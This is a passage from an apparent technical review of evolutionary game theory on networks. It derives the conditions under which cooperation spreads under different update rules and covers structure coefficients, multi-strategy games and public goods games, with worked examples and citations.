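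To find q(C|C), count the links between cooperators. A defector who becomes a cooperator adds one such link, to the neighbour it copied, and on average (k − 1)q(C|D) links to its other neighbours. A cooperator who becomes a defector has copied a defector, so only its other k − 1 neighbours can be cooperators, and on average (k − 1)q(C|C) links disappear. The gains and losses balance if

1 + (k − 1)q(C|D) = (k − 1)q(C|C).

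Among k − 1 neighbours, then, a cooperator has on average one more cooperator than a defector has. Links between cooperators and defectors must also give the same total from either side, so x[1 − q(C|C)] = (1 − x)q(C|D). Together, the two equations give

q(C|C) = x(k − 2)/(k − 1) + 1/(k − 1).

If k = 4 and only 1% of the population cooperates, about 34% of a cooperator's neighbours still cooperate.

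Now consider a cooperator and a defector who compete for a vacant place under the death-birth rule. The agent who left that place treated both of them alike, so any difference in the help they receive comes from their other k − 1 neighbours. The cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is

b(k − 1)q(C|C) − ck − b(k − 1)q(C|D) = b − ck.

The cooperator has one extra helper, whatever the number of neighbours, but it pays c for every neighbour. This is why the threshold rises with k. The fraction of cooperators drifts at the rate

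dx/dt = w(b − ck)x(1 − x)(k − 2)/(k − 1),

where one unit of time is N updates. After adding the random fluctuations around this drift, Ohtsuki and colleagues obtained a fixation probability of about 1/N + w(b − ck)/2 for a lone cooperator in a large population.

Under the birth-death rule and pairwise comparison, the competitors are direct neighbours. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than the defector does, but the defector has the cooperator as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same amount of help on average, and the cooperator's payoff is lower by ck. Cooperators do better than this on a straight border, but neutral drift produces much more ragged borders.

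Pair approximation is exact only on an infinite tree, a network without loops, and the calculation assumes that N is much larger than k. Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the result by simulating populations of 100 and 500 agents at w = 0.01, with a million runs for each fixation probability. Cooperation always needed a ratio above k, and the ratio had to be somewhat higher in the smaller population.

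### Competitors one step and two steps away

A second derivation avoids the approximation and explains the extra amount that small populations need. Allen and Nowak (2014), in *Games on graphs*, start by asking whom an agent competes with. Under the death-birth rule, the agents who compete for a vacant place are all neighbours of that place, so they are two steps from one another. Selection favours cooperation if a cooperator earns more, on average, than the agents two steps away from it. Under pairwise comparison, each agent competes with its direct neighbours, so a cooperator has to earn more than they do. The same condition applies to the birth-death rule, because an agent loses its place to the offspring of a neighbour, and successful neighbours have more offspring.

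To compare these payoffs, we need to know how likely agents at different distances are to use the same strategy. Weak selection hardly changes the pattern that neutral drift produces, so we can assume neutral drift, where each agent got its strategy from a random neighbour, who got it from a random neighbour, and so on. Tracing a strategy back in time is therefore a random walk on the network. The walks traced back from two agents eventually meet at a common source, and the expected time until they meet is the agents' coalescence time. If new strategies rarely appear, the chance that two agents use different strategies is proportional to their coalescence time.

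Let τₙ be the average coalescence time of two agents at opposite ends of a random walk of n steps, and pₙ the chance that such a walk ends where it started. On a regular network,

τₙ₊₁ = τₙ + Npₙ − 1.

Adding a step to the walk traces one of the two strategies back by one step, which shortens the time until they meet by one unit. But if the n-step walk had returned to its start, both ends were the same agent, so the extra step separates two walks that had already met and adds N to that time on average.

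A walk of no steps is always at its start, so p₀ = 1. A one-step walk can't be back, so p₁ = 0. After two steps, a walk is back with probability p₂ = 1/k, because one of the k possible second steps reverses the first. The coalescence times, which *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* also gives for a wider class of networks, are therefore

τ₁ = N − 1, τ₂ = N − 2, τ₃ = N + N/k − 3.

Under the death-birth rule, we compare a cooperator with an agent two steps away. The cooperator certainly pays c, while the other agent pays it only if it cooperates too, so the cooperator's extra cost is proportional to cτ₂. The cooperator receives help from agents one step away from itself, and the other agent from agents three steps away from the cooperator. The cooperator's extra benefit is proportional to b(τ₃ − τ₁). Selection favours cooperation if b(τ₃ − τ₁) > cτ₂, or

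b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

For 100 agents with four neighbours each, the three coalescence times are 99, 98 and 122. The condition is 23b > 98c, so b/c must be above about 4.26. With 10,000 agents, the threshold is 4.002. The threshold rises steeply as k approaches N/2, and if k is N/2 or more, no value of b/c is high enough. This includes the well-mixed population, where k = N − 1.

Under pairwise comparison or the birth-death rule, the cost difference is proportional to cτ₁ and the benefit difference to b(τ₂ − τ₁). The condition is then −b > c(N − 1), which cannot hold if b and c are positive. Agents two steps apart are slightly more alike than direct neighbours, because a two-step walk sometimes leads back to the same agent. A cooperator's neighbours therefore receive slightly more help than the cooperator itself.

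In a large population, only the terms containing N matter, and both conditions compare c with b times a chance of return. Two-step competition involves walks of one and two steps, whose chances of return are 0 and 1/k, so it requires b/k > c. One-step competition involves only the one-step walk, so it requires 0 > c. Imitation that includes oneself is a mixture of the two. Allen and Nowak found that it gives weight 2/(k + 2) to the comparison with direct neighbours and k/(k + 2) to the comparison with agents two steps away. The benefit term is therefore b/k × k/(k + 2) = b/(k + 2), which explains the threshold of k + 2.

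Populations can also mix the two rules. *Mixed updating in structured populations* (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Zukewich and co-workers that if a fraction δ of updates follow the death-birth rule and the rest follow the birth-death rule, the threshold for b/c is k/δ. On a square lattice with half the updates of each kind, b/c must therefore exceed 8.

Triangles also make no difference in this derivation, because a walk needs three steps to go round a triangle and none of the formulas contains p₃. All regular networks with the same N and k therefore have the same threshold. In the simulations with stronger selection, however, clustered lattices had much larger effects than random networks.

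### Where the effects of a gift end up

*Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph* (Taylor, Day and Wild, 2007) reached the same finite-population condition through inclusive fitness. This method from evolutionary biology adds up an act's effects on everyone in the population, weighting each effect by that individual's genetic relatedness to the actor. Population size is constant, so if a gift enables a neighbour to have more offspring, the extra offspring must displace someone.

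Under the birth-death rule, the recipient's extra offspring displace the recipient's neighbours. These include the giver, and on average they are more closely related to the giver than the recipient is. The total effect of helping is −b − c(N − 1), so even a gift that costs nothing slightly harms the giver's strategy. Under the death-birth rule, the recipient gains at the expense of its rivals for vacant places, who live two steps from the recipient and are less closely related to the giver. The total effect is b(N/k − 2) − c(N − 2), which is positive if b/c exceeds the threshold above.

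Taylor and colleagues calculated that, with k = 3, b/c must be above 3.4 for cooperation to spread on two linked rings of 18 agents each, and above 6 on two linked rings of five. They also simulated networks of 6 to 20 agents with c = 0.1, and the formula accurately predicted when cooperation would spread even though selection was not especially weak. Their proof covers networks that look the same from any pair of agents. Chen (2011), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, proved the benefit-to-cost rules for death-birth and imitation updating on every finite regular network, with any initial number of cooperators placed at random.

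*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* extends the argument to benefits that spread beyond direct neighbours, as when microbes release a useful chemical into their surroundings. In a large population with one-step competition, selection favours production only if the producer's own share of the benefit exceeds the cost. With two-step competition, the producer's share plus the average share of one neighbour must exceed the cost. Suppose a cell on a square lattice makes a product with a total benefit of 10 at a cost of 2. The cell absorbs 10% of the benefit, and each of its four neighbours absorbs 15%. Selection favours production under the death-birth rule, because 1 + 1.5 is more than 2, but not under the birth-death rule, where only the producer's 1 counts. The amount absorbed by cells beyond the four neighbours doesn't affect either result.

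The birth-death rule gives cooperation no support even if agents play with one set of neighbours and compete with another. Allen and Nowak therefore consider it incomplete to say, as biologists often do, that the rule fails because agents help and compete with the same neighbours, so that the two effects cancel. Under the death-birth rule, separating the two sets hurts cooperation. In a large symmetric network, the threshold then depends on the chance that a walk returns to its start after one step to a game partner and one step along a copying link. If each agent plays with four others and can copy four, but only two agents belong to both sets, this chance is 2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/8, and the threshold rises from 4 to 8.

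### Births, deaths and misleading names

*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* shows that the order of birth and death is not what makes "death-birth" and "birth-death" updating differ. The study compares four rules, using a capital letter to mark the step that fitness affects.

| Rule | First step | Second step | Selection favours cooperation in a large population if |
|---|---|---|---|
| death-Birth | a random agent dies | fitter neighbours are more likely to fill its place | b/c > k |
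| birth-Death | a random agent reproduces | less fit neighbours are more likely to lose their place to the offspring | b/c > k |
| Birth-death | fitter agents are more likely to reproduce | the offspring replaces a random neighbour | never |
| Death-birth | less fit agents are more likely to die | a random neighbour fills the place | never |

If fitness affects deaths instead of births, the results for the two update orders are reversed. Cooperation can succeed when fitness matters in the second step, because the competitors are then neighbours of the same agent and so two links apart. It fails when fitness matters in the first step, where the whole population competes. In that case, an agent benefits from its own high fitness but is harmed by that of its direct neighbours, which either produce more offspring that can replace it or leave fewer vacant places for its own offspring.

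Pairwise comparison shows that local competition alone isn't enough to support cooperation. Competition under this rule is very local, since it involves only an agent and one neighbour, but these two are one step apart.

The distinction also matters in other pairwise games. In a large population on a regular network, selection under the death-birth rule favours cooperation over defection if

σR + S > T + σP, with σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1).

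*Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* describes the structure coefficient σ as a summary of how a network and an update rule affect the choice between two strategies. It gives extra weight to the payoffs that agents earn against others with the same strategy. Under the birth-death rule, σ is the same as in a well-mixed population, where it is 1 if N is large. On a lattice where each agent has four neighbours, σ is 5/3 under the death-birth rule, so with Nowak and May's payoffs (R = 1, T = b and S = P = 0), selection favours cooperation if the temptation b is below 5/3. Under the birth-death rule or pairwise comparison, b must be below 1, which leaves no temptation to defect.

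### Links of unequal strength

People spend more time with some contacts than with others. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* covers networks in which every agent's link strengths add up to the same total, as if all agents had the same amount of time to divide among their contacts. In a large population, the death-birth threshold is an effective number of neighbours instead of k. For a single agent, this number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of its time. Someone who spends 70% of the time with one contact and 10% with each of three others has 1/(0.49 + 0.03) ≈ 1.9 effective neighbours. If everyone divides their time like this, b/c has to exceed only about 1.9, although each agent has four contacts.

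If agents differ, the threshold is a weighted harmonic mean of their effective numbers, which small values dominate. Suppose half the population is arranged in a ring, the members of the other half are all linked to one another, and very weak links join the two halves. As the population grows, the average number of contacts grows without limit, but the threshold approaches 4. A few close contacts can therefore sustain cooperation even in a highly connected society.

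The birth-death rule never favours cooperation on any of these networks. *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* (Chowdhury, 2026) showed that it can do so on networks where the totals differ, which had been an open question. For any b/c above 1, every network with at least six agents and a path through all of them has some set of link strengths for which the rule favours cooperation. With these link strengths, some agents pass their strategy on easily but rarely receive one. Each such agent and its followers soon share a strategy, so blocks of cooperators compete with blocks of defectors. If b/c is only slightly above 1, the link strengths have to differ enormously. Numerical searches of all networks with three to eight agents and equal link strengths found none where the rule favours cooperation.

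### What weak selection assumes

These results describe the limit as w approaches zero on a fixed network. They assume that payoffs barely affect which strategies end up next to each other, so the whole calculation can use the neutral pattern. Payoffs change a strategy's chance of taking over only slightly. With b = 5, c = 1, k = 4, N = 100 and w = 0.001, Chen's formula gives a lone cooperator a 1.034% chance of taking over, compared with 1% under neutral drift.

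A given w also has a stronger effect in a larger population. Takeovers take longer, so selection has more time to act in the same direction, and random fluctuations are smaller. The formula for the fixation probability is accurate only if w × N × (b − ck) is well below 1. If b − ck = 1, w must be far below 0.01 for 100 agents and far below 0.0001 for 10,000.

*The limits of weak selection and large population size* (Sample and Allen, 2016) examines whether the order of these two limits matters in well-mixed populations. The order matters when a lone cooperator's chance of taking over is compared with that of a neutral strategy, which is 1/N. In a stag hunt with R = 5, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the cooperator's chance is above 1/N if the weak-selection limit is taken first. It is below 1/N if the large-population limit is taken first, because cooperators earn less than defectors while they are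 rare and almost always die out before they are common enough to benefit. The order does not affect whether a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector, which is one reason to prefer that comparison.

Stronger selection can change the conclusions. In the lattice simulations with pairwise comparison, cooperators survived even when the temptation b was somewhat above 1, the threshold in the weak-selection limit. Payoffs in those simulations help shape the clusters, an effect that the neutral pattern leaves out. No comparable theory exists for strong selection. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* notes that predicting the outcome of a game on a general network under strong selection is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient method is known. Wang and colleagues report that calculations are feasible only for special structures, such as a star, in which one agent is linked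 to all the others. For most other networks, researchers have to run simulations to go beyond weak selection.

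## Pairwise games with more than two strategies

So far, agents could only cooperate or defect. People and animals often have other options, such as helping only those who help back, and a third strategy can change the contest between the first two. In 2006 Ohtsuki and Nowak found a simple way to analyze pairwise games with any number of strategies. Under weak selection, a population on a large regular network evolves like a well-mixed population that plays a game with different payoffs.

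### The replicator equation on a network

Let aᵢⱼ be the payoff of strategy i against strategy j, so that strategy i earns πᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼaᵢⱼ on average in a well-mixed population. On a regular network where each agent has k neighbours, with k above 2, the replicator equation becomes

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[Σⱼ xⱼ(aᵢⱼ + bᵢⱼ) − π̄].

The only change is the correction bᵢⱼ, which depends on k and the update rule. It is unrelated to the benefit b of the donation game.

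| Update rule | Correction bᵢⱼ |
|---|---|
| Birth-death, pairwise comparison | (aᵢᵢ + aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ − aⱼⱼ) / (k − 2) |
| Death-birth | [(k + 1)aᵢᵢ + aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ − (k + 1)aⱼⱼ] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)] |
| Imitation including oneself | [(k + 3)aᵢᵢ + 3aᵢⱼ − 3aⱼᵢ − (k + 3)aⱼⱼ] / [(k + 3)(k − 2)] |

The first line follows from pair approximation. Suppose two neighbours use strategies i and j. Each plays the other and its k − 1 remaining neighbours. On average, one of those k − 1 shares its strategy because of past copying, and the other k − 2 are like a random sample of the population. The first agent therefore earns aᵢⱼ + aᵢᵢ + (k − 2)πᵢ and the second earns aⱼᵢ + aⱼⱼ + (k − 2)πⱼ. The difference, divided by k − 2, is πᵢ − πⱼ + bᵢⱼ, the well-mixed comparison plus the correction.

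Under the death-birth rule, the competitors are neighbours of a vacant place and usually not of each other. Each still has one extra neighbour with the same strategy. Both also played the agent who left, and that agent was more likely than a random member of the population to use strategy i or strategy j, by 1/k in each case. Payoffs against a competitor's own strategy therefore get an extra weight of 1 + 1/k, and payoffs against its rival's strategy get an extra weight of 1/k, a ratio of k + 1 to 1.

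Local competition therefore rewards a strategy for doing well against itself and for earning more from its rival than the rival earns from it. Ohtsuki and Nowak call these effects assortativeness and spite. The two have equal weight under birth-death updating. If k = 3, assortativeness has four times the weight of spite under the death-birth rule and twice the weight under imitation. A correction that helps one strategy hurts its rival by the same amount (bᵢⱼ = −bⱼᵢ), and all the corrections shrink towards zero as k grows.

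### Games with two strategies

In a well-mixed donation game, cooperators earn c less than defectors. Under birth-death updating the correction for a cooperator against a defector is

[(b − c) − c − b] / (k − 2) = −2c/(k − 2),

which is negative whatever the benefit, so cooperators never gain. Under the death-birth rule the correction is [kb − (k + 2)c]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)]. Adding it to −c gives

k(b − kc) / [(k + 1)(k − 2)],

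which is positive if b/c > k, the same threshold as before.

In the donation game, only one strategy can win, but other prisoner's dilemmas can turn into different kinds of game. With R = 5, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 1 on a network with k = 3, the correction for cooperators under the death-birth rule is 2, and the equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x). Cooperators and defectors then coexist in equal numbers, as they might in a snowdrift game. With R = 15, S = 0, T = 16 and P = 8, the game becomes like a stag hunt, in which cooperation takes over if more than five-sevenths of the population cooperate at the start and otherwise dies out.

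The equation also helps explain Hauert and Doebeli's simulations of the snowdrift game. Under birth-death updating or pairwise comparison, the correction favours cooperators only if b/c is above 3/2, for any k. In Hauert's notation this means r below 1/2, which fits their finding that a lattice raised cooperation only for small r. With k = 4, cooperators disappear if b/c is below 7/6. Under the death-birth and imitation rules, the network always raises cooperation in this game. The equation matches the simulations only qualitatively, because Hauert and Doebeli did not use weak selection.

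### Which strategies resist invasion

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can resist a small number of agents with any other strategy. In a large well-mixed population, a resident strategy A resists B if A earns more against A than B does. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2008), in *Evolutionary Stability on Graphs*, worked out the condition on networks. For the birth-death rule it is

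(k − 1)a(AA) + a(AB) > (k − 1)a(BA) + a(BB),

where a(AB) is what A earns against B.

The condition can be pictured geometrically. Each invader has on average one other invader among its neighbours, so the invaders behave as if they stood in a thin line surrounded by residents. The invader at the tip of the line and the resident next to it each play k − 1 residents and one invader. If the resident earns more, the line tends to shrink.

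Network structure can reverse the well-mixed result. Suppose A earns 1 against A and 3 against B, while B earns 2 against A and 0 against B. In a well-mixed population B invades, because 2 is more than 1. On a network with k = 3, the resident at the tip earns 2 × 1 + 3 = 5 and the invader earns 2 × 2 + 0 = 4, so A is stable. In a second game, A earns 2 against A and 0 against B, while B earns 1 against A and 3 against B. A is stable in a well-mixed population, but on the network the resident earns 4 and the invader earns 5. B spreads partly because it reduces the payoffs of the residents it competes with. Both reversals also occur under the death-birth and imitation rules.

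Ohtsuki and Nowak tested the conditions by switching 100 of 10,000 agents to the invading strategy and counting the invaders after each agent had about five chances to update. The theory predicted the results well on random regular networks with three to six neighbours per agent. On lattices, its predictions were very good with three neighbours, fairly good with four, and poor with six, where the lattice contains many triangles.

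Triangles did not affect the threshold for the donation game, because the help an agent receives from a neighbour does not depend on what the agent itself does. Who has the advantage therefore depends only on how alike pairs of agents are. In most other games, a payoff depends on the combination of both players' strategies, so patterns of three agents also matter. Pair approximation ignores these patterns, so the corrected payoffs are less reliable on highly clustered networks.

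### Unequal neighbourhoods and unequal payoffs

*Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (Cassese, 2018) extends the equation to populations made up of large communities with few links between them. Agents in the same community have the same number of neighbours, but this number differs between communities. The correction is an average over the communities, weighted by size. If half the agents have three neighbours and half have five, the death-birth threshold for cooperation under this equation is about b/c = 3.5. This is below the average of four neighbours because the correction is larger where agents have few neighbours.

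McAvoy and Hauert (2015), in *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games*, let payoffs depend on where the players are, as when helping is easier in some places than in others. Under weak selection, one can average the payoffs over all links and then apply the same correction. For the donation game under the death-birth rule, cooperation increases if the average benefit divided by the average cost is above k, however the costs and benefits are distributed. In the snowdrift game the distribution matters, because how two shovellers divide the work depends on both their costs.

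### Rock-paper-scissors

With three strategies, a population can go round in circles. Ohtsuki and Nowak give an example with these payoffs to the strategy on the left:

| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Paper | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Scissors | −1 | 6 | 2 |

Paper takes over a population of rock players, since it earns 1 against rock while rock earns 0 against itself. Scissors takes over from paper in the same way, and rock from scissors. All three strategies earn the same average payoff at a particular mixture. If the population starts near this mixture, the strategy frequencies circle around it and can spiral inwards or outwards.

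If agents at the mixture would earn more on average against their own strategy (Σ xᵢaᵢᵢ) than against random partners (π̄), a strategy benefits from becoming common, and the swings around the mixture grow instead of shrinking. In a game with three strategies, the growth rate of the swings is half the difference between these two averages.

The corrections cancel out in π̄ and are zero for a strategy against itself. A network can therefore reverse the spiral only by changing the mixture. The table shows the results for k = 3.

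| Population | Rock, paper, scissors at the mixture | Average payoff against own strategy | Average payoff against random partners | Growth rate | Spiral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 50%, 21%, 29% | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1/28 | outwards |
| Birth-death, pairwise comparison | 40%, 26%, 34% | 1.71 | 1.64 | 1/30 | outwards |
| Imitation including oneself | 32%, 17%, 51% | 1.72 | 1.77 | −12/475 | inwards |
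| Death-birth | 22%, 11%, 67% | 1.77 | 1.87 | −2/39 | inwards |

In the first two cases, the population cycles through rock, paper and scissors, each time coming closer to everyone playing the same strategy. In a finite population, two of the three strategies eventually die out. In the other two cases, the population settles down and all three strategies coexist. How agents copy can therefore determine whether all three strategies survive, even when the game and network are the same.

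Some cycles are less sensitive. If rock, paper and scissors are interchangeable, with the same payoffs for every win, loss and tie, the mixture stays at one-third each and the network can't reverse the spiral. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, every correction is a fixed multiple of the original payoff, so the network changes only the speed.

### One number for two strategies

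The replicator equation describes how an infinite population changes from a given starting point. In a finite population where agents occasionally mutate, meaning they adopt a random strategy, no strategy is lost permanently, so strategies can be compared by how common they are in the long run. For two strategies under weak selection, the condition σR + S > T + σP again determines which is more common.

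*Strategy selection in structured populations* (Tarnita, Ohtsuki et al., 2009) proved that, for almost any population structure and update rule, a single structure coefficient σ is enough to determine whether selection favors cooperation for given payoffs. Under weak selection, the average frequency of cooperators is a linear function of the four payoffs. The update rule distinguishes the two strategies only by their payoffs, so swapping their names must leave the condition for favoring cooperation unchanged. R and P therefore have the same weight, and so do S and T. Only the ratio of these two weights, σ, matters.

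It follows that one can find σ from the donation game alone and use it for every other game between two strategies. If cooperation is favoured above a benefit-to-cost ratio of B, then

σ = (B + 1)/(B − 1).

On a large regular network, B = k gives the known death-birth value of (k + 1)/(k − 1), and B = k + 2 gives the imitation value of (k + 3)/(k + 1). In a population of N agents, the death-birth value is [(k + 1)N − 4k]/[(k − 1)N]. For 100 agents with four neighbours each, this is about 1.61, compared with 1.67 in the large-population limit.

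The average number of neighbours isn't enough to determine σ. In a large population, a ring and a star both have an average of about two neighbours per agent, but under the death-birth rule σ approaches 3 on the ring and is exactly 1 on the star. The mutation rate also affects σ. In simulations of a ring of five agents, σ was 1.27 when 20% of offspring took a random strategy, compared with 1.4 when mutation is rare.

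The coefficient also omits much about how selection acts at different strategy frequencies. With k = 3 under the death-birth rule, σ is 2, and the condition gives a tie both for the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 and for the earlier game with payoffs 5, 0, 8 and 1. But selection has no effect at any frequency in the donation game, while in the other game it keeps pushing the population back to an equal mixture.

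### Two numbers for three or more

In 2011 Tarnita, Wage and Nowak, in *Multiple strategies in structured populations*, extended the result to any number of strategies. With n strategies, selection favours strategy i if its long-run average frequency is above 1/n. For this condition we need four averages, all of which give every strategy equal weight:

- Eᵢ is what strategy i earns against all the strategies, including itself.
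- Gᵢ is what all the strategies earn against i.
- D is what strategies earn against themselves.
- Ē is the average of Eᵢ over all strategies.

Selection then favours strategy i if

(σ₁aᵢᵢ + Eᵢ − Gᵢ − σ₁D) + σ₂(Eᵢ − Ē) > 0.

The first part averages the two-way contests between i and each of the other strategies. It determines the outcome when mutation is very rare, because σ₂ then approaches zero. The population then nearly always has a single strategy, and one mutant at a time either takes over or disappears. In this limit σ₁ equals the two-strategy σ, so the known values for networks still apply.

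The second part compares strategies when all are equally common. It outweighs the first part when mutation is frequent, because mutation keeps the frequencies near 1/n, and strategy i then only needs an above-average payoff against this mixture. Tarnita and colleagues conjecture that population structure then has no effect in a large class of models.

At intermediate mutation rates, the results of two-strategy games are not enough to predict which strategy selection favours among three or more. With two strategies, the condition depends on a single coefficient, σ = (2σ₁ + σ₂)/(2 + σ₂). A population with σ₁ = 2 and σ₂ = 0 and one with σ₁ = 3 and σ₂ = 2 both have σ = 2. Selection therefore favours the same strategy in both populations in every two-strategy game, but it can favour different ones when there are three strategies. Games with three strategies are enough to measure both σ₁ and σ₂,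 which then apply to games with any larger number of strategies.

### Tit-for-tat and its weak ally

Even if mutation is rare, the result of one contest between two strategies can be misleading. Suppose two neighbours play the donation game for several rounds before anyone updates. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, so a defector can exploit it only once.

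Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007), in *Direct Reciprocity on Graphs*, studied such reciprocators against permanent defectors. In a large well-mixed population, reciprocators can keep defectors out once they are common, but they can't spread while they are rare. On a network they can do both, even under birth-death updating. With the corrected payoffs, an average of five rounds and k = 3, rare reciprocators spread if b/c is above 1.75 under the birth-death rule and above about 1.32 under the death-birth rule. However, common reciprocators need a higher ratio to keep defectors out under birth-death updating (1.375) than in a well-mixed population (1.25).

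Tarnita and colleagues add a third strategy, unconditional cooperation. With payoffs averaged over five rounds and rare mutation, permanent defection falls below its neutral share of the population if b/c is above these values:

| Strategies present | Well-mixed, or birth-death on a large regular network | Death-birth, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Defection and unconditional cooperation | never | 3 |
| Defection and tit-for-tat | 1.5 | 1.22 |
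| All three | 4 | 1.86 |

If b/c is 2 in a well-mixed population, selection favours tit-for-tat over defection when these are the only two strategies, but it favours defection when unconditional cooperation is also available. Unconditional cooperators earn as much as tit-for-tat players when there are no defectors, so they can replace tit-for-tat players by chance. Defectors then easily replace the unconditional cooperators.

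The network changes the pairwise comparisons in the formula enough to reverse the overall result for defection. With b = 2 and c = 1, defection in a well-mixed population scores +2 against unconditional cooperation and −0.4 against tit-for-tat, so it has an overall advantage. Under the death-birth rule with k = 3, the scores are +1 and −1.4, so it has an overall disadvantage.

Mutation can also change the result. In a large well-mixed population, σ₁ is 1 and σ₂ is the population size times the mutation rate. With b = 3.5, c = 1 and five rounds, the two parts of the condition for defection are 0.133 and −0.044σ₂, so selection favours defection if σ₂ is below 3 and opposes it above that. Defectors do well against a population of pure cooperators, but less well when tit-for-tat players are always present.

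Repetition and population structure can also depend on each other. Tarnita and colleagues modelled a population divided into groups, where agents play only within their group but compete with everyone to reproduce. Offspring usually stay in the parent's group, and ν is the population size times the chance that they pick a group at random. With rare strategy mutation, repetition alone cannot make selection oppose defection if b/c is below 3, however many rounds agents play. Groups alone cannot do it if b/c is below

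1 + (ν + 3)/[ν(ν + 2)],

however many groups there are. At ν = 0.5 this threshold is 3.8. If b/c is 2, neither is enough by itself, but enough rounds and enough groups together are. Some movement between groups helps, but if it is very rare or very frequent, the population behaves as if it were well mixed. *Impact of migration on the multi-strategy selection in finite group-structured populations* later supplied exact values of both coefficients for group-structured populations of any finite size.

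All these conditions assume weak selection. *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks* simulated stronger selection among many strategies, in a model where players take part in several repeated games at once. With a benefit of 4 in one of the games, permanent defectors dominated the well-mixed population. On networks, unconditional cooperators and a strategy similar to tit-for-tat together dominated, and players cooperated 99% of the time. With a benefit of 1.5, almost everyone defected in both settings. At weak selection, the population structure had little effect on which strategy was most common.

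## Group games and when they reduce to pairwise games

The conditions for cooperation described so far are for two-player games. They also apply to group games that give exactly the same payoffs as a set of pairwise games. Other group games need a separate theory, and in some of them a network can make cooperation harder even under the death-birth rule.

### When payoffs follow a straight line

In a public goods game with G players, a contributor gives rc/G to each of the G − 1 co-players and bears a net cost of c − rc/G. Neither amount depends on what the others do, so each player might as well play a separate donation game with every co-player, with

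benefit = rc/G and cost = (c − rc/G)/(G − 1).

With G = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, each donation game has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.1. A contributor with two contributing co-players earns 3 × 3/5 − 1 = 0.8 in the group game and 2 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.8 in the four donation games. The benefit-to-cost ratio is r(G − 1)/(G − r), which is 6 here. It grows without limit as r approaches G, because at r = G a contributor gets the whole contribution back.

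For other games with two strategies, let a(j) be the payoff of a cooperator with j cooperating co-players, and b(j) that of a defector. In a sum of pairwise games, replacing a defecting co-player with a cooperating one always changes a player's payoff by the same amount. So a(j) and b(j) must both be linear in j, and any game in which they are is a sum of pairwise games. McAvoy and Hauert (2015), in *Structure coefficients and strategy selection in multiplayer games*, extend this to polynomials of higher degree. Games among two or three players can reproduce quadratic payoffs, and payoffs of degree m require games with up to m + 1 players. If the degree is G − 1, smaller games cannot reproduce the payoffs, and the game is irreducible.

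Papers disagree about whether the simplest case, the linear public goods game, reduces to pairwise games. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) gives a linear public goods game among three microbes as an example that pairwise games cannot reproduce. But a donation game between each pair, with benefit r/3 and cost (1 − r/3)/2, reproduces all its payoffs. *Collective behavior and evolutionary games* (2013) correctly equates a public goods game of G players with G − 1 prisoner's dilemmas.

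Linear games are exceptional, though. McAvoy and Hauert show that even a tiny bonus for groups in which everyone contributes makes the public goods game irreducible. *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities* (Pires and Broom, 2024) includes among its social dilemmas a game in which each contribution is worth ω times the one before. Unless ω is exactly 1, this game is also irreducible, because no set of smaller games can reproduce the curve of its payoffs. If ω is close to 1, however, the linear game is still a good approximation.

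### Playing with neighbours' neighbours

When every agent on a network hosts a group, two agents play one donation game for every group they share. On a square lattice with four neighbours per agent, an agent has these partners:

| Partner | Number of partners | Groups shared with each | Donation games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct neighbour | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Diagonal neighbour | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Two steps away in a straight line | 4 | 1 | 4 |

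The agent thus plays 20 donation games with 12 partners, but it can copy only four of those partners. The public goods game is still a sum of pairwise games, but these games take place on a denser network than the one along which strategies spread.

McAvoy and Hauert also consider a stricter reduction, in which only linked agents may play each other. In a group on this lattice, the host is linked to each of the other four members, but those four are not linked to each other. Pairwise games along the links can't reproduce the payoffs, so the host must also start three-player games. This restriction doesn't affect how strategies spread, because copying depends only on the payoffs agents end up with.

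As in the pairwise theory, the death-birth threshold is higher when players' game partners are not the same as the players they copy. The benefit-to-cost ratio must exceed 1/p, where p is the chance that a random walk returns to its start after one step to a game partner and one along a copying link. On the square lattice, the first step leads to a direct neighbour in 8 of 20 cases, and the second then leads back in one case out of four, so p = 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 and the ratio must exceed 10. The ratio is 4r/(5 − r), which equals 6 when r = 3, so selection favours defection. It reaches 10 at a critical synergy factor of r = 25/7, or about 3.57.

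If each agent earned its payoff only from the group it hosts, all its partners would be direct neighbours. The ratio would then only have to exceed 4, and the critical synergy factor would be 2.5. With r = 3, whether selection favours contributing therefore depends on whose groups an agent plays in.

The calculation works for other regular networks too. Two linked agents share the two groups they host and one more for each neighbour they have in common. If linked agents have t common neighbours on average, selection favours contributing under the death-birth rule when

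r > G²/(G + 2 + t).

*Evolutionary dynamics of general group interactions in structured populations* (Li, Broom and colleagues, 2016) derived the case t = 0 by pair approximation, which ignores triangles. On the lattice with eight neighbours per node, t = 3 and the formula gives 81/14, which agrees with the value of about 5.79 reported in *Public goods games on any population structure* (Wang and Su, 2024).

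| Network | Group size | Common neighbours, t | Critical r, death-birth | Critical r, pairwise comparison or well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 3 | 0 | 1.80 | 3 |
| Square lattice, four neighbours | 5 | 0 | 3.57 | 5 |
| Triangles meeting at their corners | 5 | 1 | 3.13 | 5 |
| Triangular lattice | 7 | 2 | 4.45 | 7 |
| Square lattice, eight neighbours | 9 | 3 | 5.79 | 9 |

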